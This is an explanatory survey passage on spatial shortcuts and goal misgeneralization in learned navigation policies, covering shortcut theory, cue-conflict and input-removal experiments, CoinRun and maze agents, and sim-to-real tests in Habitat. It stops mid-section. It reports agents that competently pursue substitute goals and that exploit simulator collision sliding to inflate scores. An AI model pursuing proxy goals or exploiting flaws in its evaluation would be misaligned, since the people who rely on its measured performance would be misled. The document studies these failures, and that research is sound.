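# Spurious spatial shortcuts in learned navigation: failures in robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

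## What a spatial shortcut is and why training rewards it

Many robots now learn to navigate from examples, whereas older ones followed rules that engineers wrote. Suppose a company trains a wheeled robot this way to drive to a red crate, and in every training run the crate stands at the far end of the same corridor. After training, the robot reaches the crate every time. Then someone moves the crate into a side room. The robot drives past the room's open door, steers around a chair, continues to the end of the corridor and stops where the crate used to be.

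The robot still drives as well as before, but it goes to the wrong place. During training, "go to the crate" and "go to the end of the corridor" required exactly the same movements, so a robot that had learned either one would have performed equally well. Researchers have looked for such failures in ground robots, drones and road vehicles. They are hard to catch because the robot does well in any test that resembles its training.

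### Policies, training methods and tests

A policy is the trained function that turns what a robot senses, and its goal, into movements. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes it as a mapping from current observations to future actions, with a written instruction as an optional input. A cue is any feature of the policy's input that it can use to choose a movement, such as the red of the crate, the corridor walls, or a patch of sun on the floor.

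In behaviour cloning, engineers record an expert, often a person with a joystick, and train the policy to reproduce the recorded movements. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats this as ordinary supervised learning, in which a loss function measures the gap between the policy's action and the expert's, and training shrinks it. In reinforcement learning, the policy has no expert to copy, so it tries movements and receives a numerical reward when it does well, for example when it touches the crate. Training then makes the movements that led to reward more likely.

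Trial and error on a real machine is slow and breaks things, so much of the training happens in simulation. Running the result on physical hardware is called sim-to-real. Simulators only approximate the world, and the resulting discrepancies are the "reality gap" in the title of *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025). They are one kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between the conditions of training and use.

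A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a pretrained image-and-text model. It takes written instructions and outputs movements. Its builders hope it inherits the pretrained model's ability to tell a crate from a barrel.

Any of these can be tested open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test scores the policy's predictions against a recording, and the policy receives the next recorded frame whatever it predicted. In a closed-loop test the policy controls the robot, so its actions determine which frames it receives next. The difference matters a great deal for behaviour cloning, because small errors carry the robot into positions that the expert's demonstrations do not cover. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* lists this problem, covariate shift, among the main obstacles to trustworthy use. One remedy is recovery data, which are training examples that show how to return to the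 right path after leaving it.

### What counts as a spatial shortcut

A navigation policy takes a spatial shortcut when it relies on place, layout, lighting or the robot's own heading where the task requires attention to the goal. Place is the simplest of these cues. The policy recognises where it is and goes where it always went from there. Layout is the arrangement of walls, doors, shelves or lanes, and a policy that relies on it may repeat a familiar turn in any building with a similar junction. Lighting includes brightness, shadows and the look of a particular hour or season. Heading is the direction the robot is already pointing or turning, and a policy can learn to continue a turn just because it has started one.

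All four are legitimate inputs. A robot that ignored walls, for example, could not navigate safely. The mistake is to use one of them to make a decision that only the goal should determine.

The idea of shortcuts is older than its use in robotics. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They group the possible rules into three nested sets: rules that solve the training examples, rules that also solve new examples from the same source, and rules that still work when conditions change in ways the designer would expect the system to handle. Shortcuts are in the second set but not the third.

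"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the positions no longer matched, it did no better than random guessing. It had learned to use the position of the shapes, and apparently had learned nothing usable about the shapes themselves. A test set from the same source as the training set cannot expose this, however large it is. In navigation, randomly splitting one set of recordings into training and test examples has the same weakness. A geographic split, in which training and test examples come from different places, at least keeps familiar places out of the test.

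### Lost competence and misgeneralized goals

The corridor robot still drives well, but it goes to the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing something other than the intended goal in a new situation. Many other robot failures don't involve shortcuts. If fog blinds a robot's camera and it hits a wall, for example, it has lost the ability to drive.

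Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drew the line between the two with a gridworld, a simulated board of 20 by 20 squares on which a mover goes up, down, left or right. They began with a policy that reaches a goal square which never changes, and then scripted three ways in which such a policy might behave once something does change:

- With a misgeneralized goal, it takes the shortest path to the square where the goal used to be, although the goal is now elsewhere.
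- With a failure of capability, it knows only one memorized path. Placed on a different starting square, it moves at random, and if it happens to cross the old path it follows that path to the end.
- A robust policy takes the shortest path to the goal's new square.

To tell these apart, they compared two explanations of each path τ. The first treats the mover as an agent heading for some square and averages the path's probability over every candidate goal R, weighted by its prior η(R): p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R). The second treats the mover as a "device", a fixed reflex that picks each move from the type of cell in front of it, and averages over all such reflexes to give p_dev(τ). By their definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new conditions while p_agt exceeds p_dev on average. The probability of the agent explanation was 0.9999 for the paths to the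 old goal square and about 0.07 for the memorized path.

Because the researchers wrote these paths by hand, the exercise tests the measure but doesn't show how often trained networks behave this way. The game-playing agents they trained are a separate case. They also concede that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so on a real robot someone has to draw the distinction by judging whether the robot still avoids obstacles and seems to be going somewhere.

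Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the definition beyond reinforcement learning and make it stricter by requiring that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They count a system as capable if a little further tuning would bring the ability out. Their example of plain breakdown is a simulated agent that gets stuck in one spot when they flip its view upside down. If the corridor robot's network never learned to recognise crates, Langosco and colleagues would still call its failure goal misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues probably would not. Testing whether the robot meets the stricter condition would take a retraining experiment.

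"Spatial shortcut" therefore refers to which inputs steer the policy, and "goal misgeneralization" to the behaviour that follows. The two often occur together, as in the corridor, but a shortcut can also occur without goal misgeneralization. In the gridworld, the policy that memorized a path depends entirely on location, and it wanders aimlessly when it is off that path.

### The training incentive

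Behaviour cloning scores a policy on each recorded frame by how well it predicts the expert's next movement, not by whether the robot would have reached its goal. A policy can therefore ignore the goal and still score well. Basic information theory gives a measure of how well such a policy can score.

Split the robot's input into Z, the information about the goal (an instruction, say), and X, everything else. Write A for the expert's action. The entropy H(A|X) measures in bits how uncertain the action remains once X is known: 0 if X settles it, 1 if two actions are equally likely. Under the usual loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action, the lowest average loss within reach equals the conditional entropy of the action given the inputs, a point that *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) makes for VLAs. A policy that ignores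 Z can therefore get down to H(A|X), and one that uses Z can get down to H(A|X,Z). The most that a policy can gain by using the goal information is the difference, known as the conditional mutual information:

I(A;Z|X) = H(A|X) − H(A|X,Z)

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (*CAST*, 2025) and Vierling, Ramtoula and colleagues (*InfraVLA*, 2026) both design training data for ground robots around this quantity.

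Suppose 95% of the recorded frames show a robot partway along a corridor, where the picture alone is enough to determine the next movement. The other 5% show junctions with two equally likely exits, where the instruction determines which is right. Without the instruction, the uncertainty is 0 bits in a corridor frame and 1 bit in a junction frame, so H(A|X) = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 bits. With the instruction, it is 0 in every frame. Ignoring the instruction therefore adds only 0.05 bits per frame to the loss, and a policy that ignores it still predicts the expert's movement correctly in 97.5% of frames. But the robot has an even chance of taking the right exit at each junction, so it succeeds on a route with two junctions only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time.

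Engineers can change the balance by upsampling the junction frames, so that they appear more often in training than in the recordings.

| Share of junction frames in training | Cost of ignoring the instruction | Frames predicted correctly without it | Success on a two-junction route without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 bits per frame | 97.5% | 25% |
| 50% | 0.5 bits per frame | 75% | 25% |

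The policy that ignores instructions performs exactly as badly on the route as before, but ignoring them now adds ten times as much to its training loss, so training pushes harder to change it. In real recordings, human drivers also vary their steering in ways that no input explains, and this noise could easily hide a possible reduction of 0.05 bits in the average loss.

Upsampling would not help the corridor robot. In its training data the crate never moved, so the correct movement at every doorway was always the same, and I(A;Z|X) is zero. It stays zero even if the doorway frames are drawn ten times as often. The robot needs different data, in particular counterfactual pairs, which are two examples that look the same to the robot but differ in goal or scene, so that the correct movement differs.

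A value close to this zero seems to be common in datasets with written instructions. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* points out that if a drawer is visible, the instruction is probably to open or close it, so a model can guess the instruction from the picture. *LangForce* (2026) shows that, given the picture, the mutual information between instruction and action cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction. If the picture determines the instruction, both are zero. *LangForce* concludes that the model is then prevented from learning to depend on the instruction beyond what the picture already conveys, but the algebra doesn't support a claim that strong. Zero mutual information means that a policy that reads the instruction and one that guesses it from the scene get the same loss, so something other than the data has to determine which one the model learns.

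When several predictors fit the training data equally well, the system's inductive bias, meaning the assumptions that come from its design and earlier training, determines which one it learns. Geirhos and colleagues compare the usual outcome to a principle of least effort, in which the network learns whichever predictor is easiest and a common loss function encourages it to stop there. Which predictor is easiest depends on the design. Their star-and-moon network was fully connected, with a separate weight for each position in the image, and they note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere, could not have learned that shortcut.

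Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, found the same dependence in modern robot arms. They trained several vision-language-action models (VLAs) on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own camera position, so that the view alone identified the task. When the view conflicted with the instruction, some VLAs did the task associated with the view. SmolVLA, a comparatively small model, did not, but a version with a different pretrained image-and-text model did.

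Reinforcement learning changes some of these incentives. If reward comes only on arrival, a policy that ignores the instruction at two junctions loses three quarters of its reward, and its errors are no longer diluted across thousands of easy frames. The crate that never moves is still as much of a problem, because going to the end of the corridor earns full reward. Langosco and colleagues name two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning: training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a substitute goal that correlates with the real one in training but diverges from it later. They regard both as easy to meet, which seems right.

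A navigation model can achieve a respectable success rate while often failing to respond to its instructions, as Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) showed in *NavBind*. They collected 3,252 forks from simulated indoor routes. At each fork, they held the robot's position and history fixed and gave the policy two instructions that called for different branches. Of the four navigation VLAs they tested, Uni-NaVid had the highest reported success rate on a standard benchmark, 56.1%, but it produced the same next movements under both instructions at 85.79% of the forks. StreamVLN, with a reported success rate of 54.4%, did so at 32.41%. The test covered only the next four actions, so it would miss a later reaction, but the researchers had kept only forks where the correct movements differ within four actions.

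### How datasets tie tasks to scenes

The scene in a robot dataset can unintentionally reveal the task, because recording robots is laborious and each team tends to film a few tasks in one room with one camera arrangement. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied the effects of pooling such collections. Their main case was Open X-Embodiment, a set of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. Each of the 27 sub-datasets they examined was far less varied than ordinary image datasets, and the sub-datasets hardly overlapped.

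They model this with two sub-datasets that have no tasks or scenes in common. Task and scene are independent within each sub-dataset but become dependent when the two are pooled, because the scene reveals which sub-dataset an example came from and so narrows down the task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the dependence is 4/(C + 4), where C is the sum of the task and scene entropies (a measure of their variety, in bits) within the two sub-datasets. If each sub-dataset contains a single task and a single scene, C is 0 and the dependence is complete. If each has two equally common tasks and two equally common scenes, C is 4 and the dependence is one half.

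A test on a real arm supported this. The researchers trained a VLA on one task filmed from one camera position and a second task filmed from another. When they asked for one task from the other's camera position, the arm tended to do the other task instead. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, to link the two. Their score for shortcut behaviour, which has a minimum of 0 and is based on human judgement, fell from 0.6 to 0, and the success rate in the mismatched trials rose from 0.2 to 0.75.

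More variety does not always help, though. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera positions in a simulated version from two to ten but gave each task its own position, success in the mismatched trials dropped to zero. The equivalent in navigation would be recordings pooled from several buildings, with the drivers in each building mostly going to the same few places. This is an inference, since Xing and colleagues worked only with robot arms, but the algebra does not depend on the type of robot.

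### Three grades of evidence

Sometimes a robot goes to the wrong place because it relied on a shortcut. The evidence for this explanation varies widely across recorded cases, so it helps to sort the claims into three grades: shown by changing the cue, suggested by behaviour, and not established.

A shortcut is *shown by changing the cue* when someone altered the suspected cue, or set it against the goal, and the robot's movements followed the cue. The clearest form is the cue-conflict test, a trial in which the suspected cue points one way and the goal another. In the method Gerigk and colleagues describe, if training always paired task A with cue A and task B with cue B, the test pairs task A with cue B and task B with cue A. They count how often the robot does the instructed task and, separately, how often it attempts the task that matches the cue. This avoids the common mistake of treating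 any failure as evidence of a shortcut. Changing a cue is itself a distribution shift, so a robot may fail simply because the scene is unfamiliar. Only an error in the direction the cue predicts is evidence of the shortcut.

Removing a cue can also reveal a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues recount an anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, even though rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

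Many claims are only *suggested by behaviour*, meaning that the pattern of errors fits a shortcut but also fits other explanations. The claim about the corridor robot is one example. Moving the crate shows that the crate does not control where the robot goes, but it does not show whether the robot recognises the place, follows the layout or just keeps heading in the same direction.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same ambiguity in simulated arms. When the researchers swapped the positions of two objects, five of six VLAs reached almost exclusively for the spot where the requested object had been in training, and the sixth usually did. This behaviour had two different causes, which the researchers could distinguish only by leaving the scene unchanged and asking for another object. Three of the models went to the same spot as before, so they were following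 the scene. The other three mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training, so the instruction determined which remembered location they reached for. SmolVLA was among the models that followed the scene, although Gerigk and colleagues had found it resistant to the camera-position shortcut, so resistance to one cue evidently does not carry over to another.

Pictures of a network's inner workings, such as saliency maps, are not enough on their own to raise a claim above this grade. A saliency map marks the pixels that a given method identifies as most influential on the network's output. In one model that Zhang and colleagues examined, the attention linked to the object's name moved to the object's new position, but the arm still mostly went to the old one.

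The remaining claims are *not established*. In these cases, a failure happened and a shortcut could explain it, but nobody tested whether it did, or the record has too little detail to show what the robot was responding to. This grade does not rule out a shortcut.

Each grade applies to a claim, not a whole study, so one study can receive several grades. Sun and colleagues changed only the instruction, so they have shown that Uni-NaVid's next movements at those forks mostly do not depend on it. The cue that does determine them is not established.

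## Simulation experiments that plant, move or remove a cue

Simulators give the cleanest evidence about why a policy goes wrong, because the experimenter can change one cue and hold everything else fixed. In a real building, moving a crate also changes the shadows, and the robot never starts from exactly the same spot twice. In a simulator, the experimenter can repaint the walls, leave every object in place and rerun the same trip a thousand times. The experimenter also controls the training, and can plant a cue during training and change it later, move the goal from where it always stood during training, or remove one of the policy's inputs.

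### Planting a cue in the wall colour

Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024), in *Language-Based Augmentation to Mitigate Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, planted a cue in simulated homes. A simulated robot, or agent, had to find a named object in a house it had never visited. From ProcTHOR-10k, a collection of 10,000 computer-generated homes, they kept only houses with one kitchen, one bedroom and one living room. Each room type had three possible targets, which in the kitchen were the fridge, the kettle and the apple. They then removed nearly every other difference between the houses. All chairs looked alike, each target appeared exactly once, in its usual room, and the walls had no windows or decoration.

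In all 20 training houses, kitchens had red walls, bedrooms had green walls and living rooms had blue walls. An agent looking for the bed could learn to recognise bedrooms by their furniture or just head for green walls.

The agent was EmbCLIP, which the researchers considered state of the art. It processes camera images with CLIP, a network pretrained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings (lists of numbers). A second network, with a memory of earlier steps, chooses the movements. The researchers left CLIP unchanged and trained the rest by reinforcement learning, with a large reward for success, a small one for getting closer to the target and a slight penalty for every step. Success meant stopping within a metre of the target with it in view.

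They tested it in five new layouts, with 1,080 trips for each test condition. With the training colours, it succeeded on 68% of trips. When they repainted only the target's room in one of the other two colours, its success rate fell to 30%.

Trials in which the researchers also repainted other rooms give better evidence that the agent was searching for a colour, since that drop could just mean that a red bedroom was unfamiliar. In some of these trials, a cue-conflict test that the researchers call deceptive, the learned colour moved to a wrong room. In others, no room had the learned colour. Deceptive changes reduced success the most, and the failed trips were also shorter. In one example, the agent was looking for the bed, for which the learned colour was green. It went to the living room, which was now green, ended the trip when the sofa came into view and never searched the bedroom. When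 no room was green, it explored much of the house before failing.

Hoftijzer and colleagues also checked whether CLIP's embeddings favour this shortcut. They trained a small classifier to name the room from the embedding of a single picture, with the rooms in their training colours, and then tested it on new combinations of room and colour. Even with furniture in view, it was right only 17% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing, and it labelled 94% of green kitchens as bedrooms. Colour was evidently easier to learn from these embeddings than furniture. But the classifier is a separate network, so its errors are only indirect evidence about the agent.

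### Making the colour unreliable

Their remedy, language-based augmentation, makes wall colour a poor guide during training without repainting any walls. It relies on the fact that CLIP represents words and pictures in the same way:

1. The designer describes the variations of the suspected cue in words, here "red wall", "green wall" and "blue wall".
2. CLIP converts each description into an embedding, T.
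3. The program subtracts each of these embeddings from each of the others. Every difference roughly represents a change from one wall colour to another, and three descriptions give six differences.
4. At each time step, the program picks one difference at random, multiplies it by a strength α, and adds it to the embedding I of the current camera image: I′ = I + α(Tᵢ − Tⱼ). The researchers set α to 50 after tuning it for this dataset and this cue.
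5. The program rescales the result and passes it to the network that chooses the movements.

The method is meant to make the embedding of a green living room resemble that of a red or blue one. However, it chooses a difference at random, regardless of the actual wall colour, and only two of the six differences subtract that colour. It therefore probably works less like repainting the walls and more like adding noise to whatever part of the embedding represents wall colour, though this would still discourage the shortcut.

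The method needs a variant of EmbCLIP that passes the image embedding on directly, and this variant performs worse to begin with.

| Agent | Success with training colours | Success with target's room repainted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard EmbCLIP | 68% | 30% |
| Variant, without augmentation | 45% | 14% |
| Variant, with augmentation | 39% | 30% |

Augmentation thus recovered 16 of the 31 percentage points that the variant lost, but it lowered performance by 6 points when the colours had not changed. It added very little training time. The final 30% is no better than standard EmbCLIP's result without any remedy, although the standard agent did even worse when more rooms changed colour.

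A bigger limitation is that the designer has to know what the cue is to describe it. The researchers acknowledge that anyone who knows this and can edit the simulator could simply randomise the wall colours. They hope descriptions will be more useful for cues that are harder to randomise.

### Moving the goal

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, much like the corridor robot.

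The agent might have learned to go right or to go to the wall. To find out which, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the critic, a second network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on its estimates. The two networks were trained together on the same reward but learned different substitutes for the coin, so someone who inspected only the critic would have identified the wrong cue for the agent's behavior.

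When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent missed the coin far less often. The results were less encouraging in a maze game, where the goal was a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. The agent kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent still used the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

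The difference may come from how badly the shortcut fails in the exceptions. An agent that goes right can miss a randomly placed coin completely, whereas heading for the corner still works well when the cheese is two squares away from it. The comparison is loose because the games are different, but it suggests that a few training examples with the goal somewhere quite different may help more than many with the goal slightly displaced.

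Some current models perform well when goals are moved. Salimpour and Hazara (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?*, fine-tuned several models on simulated driving. One of them, GR00T N1.6, was trained on 1,000 demonstrations of driving to ten kinds of object, and its success rate stayed above roughly 70% when the targets were in new positions. For another task, it was trained on only ten demonstrations of visiting three objects in a stated order, and it failed when the instruction gave a new order. Another model, π0.5, started to follow new orders after the same ten demonstrations but did not always finish the sequence.

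### Colour, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. This suggests that such agents favour colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed a flaw in the setup. The game shrinks each image before passing it to the agent, which erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. Even in a simulator, an experimenter can change more than intended. The researchers rebuilt the game with small mazes, pure colours and objects that stayed visible, and the first agent they trained still chose the gem.

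They then trained 100 agents the same way, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the mazes it trains on. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem, and most navigated competently either way.

The researchers attribute this to the network's input, which splits each image into three grids, for red, green and blue brightness. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one, and training doesn't favour either. An agent that uses the red grid barely registers a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. One that uses the green grid registers both objects, and presumably goes to the line because it also has the right shape. When the researchers removed the background textures and made agents choose between a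 red and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. An agent's choice in this test explained 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to a red line, so the choice of grid accounts for much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour.

Two policies trained with the same code and settings may therefore use different cues. Rare preferences are even harder to detect. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A team that tests three or four policies would probably miss such an agent, and retraining a large robot model hundreds of times to look for one would cost far too much.

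### Removing the camera or the instruction

Another approach is to remove an input and measure how often the agent still succeeds. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) did this in *Shifting the Baseline* with Room-to-Room, a task in which an agent follows written instructions to move between photographed positions in real homes. They retrained a published model with the camera image, the instructions or both replaced by zeros. The agent still received its previous move and the possible next moves as input.

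They trained the agent in two ways. In "teacher forcing", it stays on the expert's path regardless of what it predicts, as in plain behaviour cloning. In "student forcing", it follows its own choices and learns the best next move from wherever it ends up, which has much the same effect as recovery data.

| Inputs | Teacher forcing, familiar houses | Teacher forcing, new houses | Student forcing, familiar houses | Student forcing, new houses |
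|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and instruction | 27.1% | 19.6% | 38.6% | 21.8% |
| Instruction only | 23.0% | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| Camera only | 21.2% | 16.6% | 30.6% | 13.3% |
| Neither | 18.5% | 17.1% | 4.1% | 3.2% |

With teacher forcing, the agent without a camera did better in new houses than the full model, and an agent with neither a camera nor instructions did nearly as well. With student forcing, the full model did clearly better. Thomason and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration helped the full model connect words with images.

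The camera-only results are the most relevant to spatial shortcuts. With student forcing, an agent that was not told where to go reached the correct destination on 30.6% of routes in familiar houses and 13.3% in new ones. It had probably learned where routes through the familiar houses tend to lead. However, retraining without an input measures how well an agent can navigate with the remaining inputs, and a model that has every input may not use them in the same way.

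These scores are now out of date. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose AI models a camera view and four basic movements in a version of the task with continuous movement. The best succeeded on 82–83% of 100 routes, compared with 94% for a human tester.

### Why familiar houses are easier

Most early Room-to-Room agents scored 10 to 31 percentage points higher in their training houses than in new ones. Zhang, Tan and Bansal (2020), in *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, traced this gap to the camera input. Their agent scored 56.1% in familiar houses and 47.5% in new ones. Without camera input, it no longer did better in familiar houses, scoring 38.5% there and 41.0% in new ones.

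They then divided the training houses by floor, trained the agent on one part and tested it on the other. Success was 62.5% on routes that crossed the training routes, 47.8% on other floors of the same houses and 42.4% in new houses. The agent thus did better the closer it was to places it had already seen.

To find out what the camera contributed, the researchers replaced the agent's detailed image features with coarser ones. Using probabilities for 1,000 object labels nearly closed the gap in success between familiar and new houses, but mostly because success in familiar houses fell by 9 points. Using estimates of how much of each view was wall, chair and so on worked better, with success rates of 52.6% in familiar houses and 53.3% in new ones. A smaller gap alone therefore doesn't show that a remedy works, because the gap can also shrink when the agent gets worse in familiar places.

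Zhang, Tan and Bansal found a similar effect outdoors, in the street-navigation dataset Touchdown. Their agent scored 15.0% and 14.2% on the original evaluation sets, which did not separate places seen in training from new ones. When they divided the city by latitude, it scored 17.5% in the training area and 5.3% outside it.

These experiments show that the advantage of familiar houses depends on detailed appearance. The agent's behaviour at most suggests that it followed remembered places instead of its instructions, since it may just have recognised a familiar kitchen more reliably. The problem persists in *NavOne* (2026), where a navigation model that received only colour maps seen from above succeeded on 36% of routes in familiar buildings and 20% in new ones.

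### Repeating the removal tests on current models

Recent studies usually blank out the instruction after training instead of retraining the model without it. This tests the trained policy directly, but a blank instruction is unfamiliar input and could cause failures on its own. High success without an instruction is therefore more informative than a sharp drop in success.

Results for simulated robot arms vary widely. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that three models did well with an instruction on tasks where the scene gives strong clues to what to do. Without one, OFT still succeeded 96% of the time, π0.5 31.6% and SmolVLA never. π0.5's success rate fell to 5.8% on tasks where the scene was ambiguous. This fits the information-theoretic argument that an instruction matters only to the extent that the image doesn't already determine the action. *LangForce* found that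 a model trained without instructions scored 44.6% over 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

In other tests, models relied more on language. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) replaced instructions with random sentences, and success fell for all four policies it examined. *Think Hierarchically, Act Dynamically* (2025) reports that its navigation model's success rate fell by 14 percentage points when the instruction was removed and by 9 when vision was removed.

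*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) examined four current instruction-following models and found that they respond to all their inputs. Blurring the older half of the stored images reduced success by 9 points at most, while blurring 90% of them left success rates between 14% and 36%. But the models were about as sensitive to parts of the image that people had judged irrelevant as to relevant parts. The researchers mention shortcuts as one possible reason, along with overfitting and too little variety in the data, so the results do not establish that the models use shortcuts.

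Sun and colleagues gave the robot a different valid instruction at the forks, which avoids the problem of unfamiliar blank instructions. *MiniVLA-Nav v1* (2026), a navigation dataset, recommends a similar baseline with random or incorrect instructions to measure how much of a policy's success comes from heading for whatever is in view.

### From possible to common

Hoftijzer and colleagues deliberately used few training houses and made wall colour predict the room perfectly. In the basic versions of CoinRun and the maze, the goal never moved. Such experiments show that a policy can take a shortcut when the training data contain one, but not how often ordinary training data do. The removal tests come closer to measuring this because they use datasets that weren't designed to contain a shortcut, but they rarely identify the cue.

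ProcTHOR may contain a natural example. Its generator always puts some small objects on larger ones, such as a pen on a bedroom desk. Hoftijzer and colleagues point out that an agent might learn to find the pen only there, but they did not test this.

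## The same policy tested in simulation and on a physical robot

A policy that succeeds in a simulated building may fail in the real one. To check for this, researchers scan a physical room, load the scan into a simulator and run the policy through the same trips in both.

A policy may do worse on the robot for at least three reasons. It may have exploited a flaw in the simulator, such as unrealistic walls or, for some driving policies, artefacts in the rendered images. The real camera images may differ from those it saw in training, or the robot may move differently from its simulated version. Only the first is a shortcut in the strict sense, because the policy has learned a rule that fails outside training. Even that isn't a spatial shortcut if the policy still heads for the right goal.

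### Nine agents in one laboratory

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, asked whether the agent that does best in simulation also does best on a robot. They used Habitat, a simulator that renders scanned buildings and was used for a public navigation competition in 2019. The agent was given the distance and direction to a point and had to reach it. It always received its own position and heading, and it could turn 30 degrees, move forward 25 centimetres or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the point.

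The researchers used reinforcement learning to train nine agents in 72 scanned buildings. Some agents received colour images, some depth measurements, and some depth that another network had estimated from colour images. The training also differed in how much random error it added to the agents' movements and in how the simulated walls behaved.

The test site was a 6.5-by-10-metre laboratory room that was not in the training data. The researchers placed cardboard obstacles in three arrangements and scanned each one. Every agent made five trips in each arrangement, repeated three times, both in the scan and on a small wheeled robot, for a total of 810 runs. The physical half took about 40 hours, while a simulated test took less than a minute.

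To compare the two sets of scores, they defined the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). Write sᵢ for the score of policy i in simulation, rᵢ for its score on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ for the averages over all policies:

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

SRCC is the Pearson correlation between policies' scores in simulation and their scores on the robot. A value near 1 means that policies with higher simulated scores also tend to have higher real ones, and a value near 0 means that the simulated scores are little help in choosing between policies. SRCC does not measure how much worse policies do on the robot overall. It would still be 1 if every policy did exactly half as well there as in simulation, so a team deciding whether a robot is good enough to use also needs the real scores.

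With the competition's settings, SRCC for the success rate was only 0.18. All but one of the agents succeeded on nearly every simulated trip, but their success on the robot varied widely. SRCC was 0.603 for success weighted by path length (SPL), which multiplies each success by the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, so detours lower the score. When the agents were ranked by SPL, nine of the 36 pairs changed order between simulation and reality.

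### Sliding along walls

One reason for the low correlation was how Habitat handled collisions. When an agent drove into an obstacle, it slid along the surface, as characters do in many video games. Agents learned to cut corners by sliding. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line between its start and end, even if the line passed through a wall, so a route could appear shorter than the shortest possible one. The physical robot had bump sensors that forced it to stop on contact.

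Kadian and colleagues then looked for the simulator settings that gave the highest SRCC. They tried eleven levels of movement error, each with sliding on and off, and the best combination was no sliding and no movement error. With the same agents tested under these settings, SRCC rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for SPL, and the number of pairs that changed order fell from nine to five.

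These improved figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings using the same real runs they used to calculate SRCC. They also suspect that their model of movement error didn't match the robot, since leaving it out gave the best fit. SRCC also depended on the quality of the scan, falling by 23% when the researchers deleted 5% of the triangles that make up the scanned surfaces.

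The researchers write that policies that rely on sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but their results for the laboratory show a much less severe failure. The table gives the average of the SPL scores they report for each agent.

| Test | Three agents trained with sliding | Six agents trained without sliding |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory scan, sliding on | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Laboratory scan, sliding off | 0.57 | 0.50 |
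| Real laboratory | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Other scanned buildings, sliding on | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Other scanned buildings, sliding off | 0.34 | 0.46 |

On the robot, the agents that had trained with sliding did slightly better than the others, even though they depended on it more. In the other scanned buildings, turning sliding off lowered their scores by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.17 for the rest. This dependence may have mattered less in the laboratory, a single room with some boxes in it and perhaps few corners worth cutting. The comparison also isn't clean, because the agents that trained with sliding trained without movement error, while the other six all trained with movement error. Sliding clearly inflated the simulated scores, but it is less clear how much it harmed the robot's performance.

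### Searching for objects in six homes

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, tested a harder task. A wheeled robot had to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed in a home it had never visited, and stop within a metre of it. They compared three systems in six homes, on 60 trips each.

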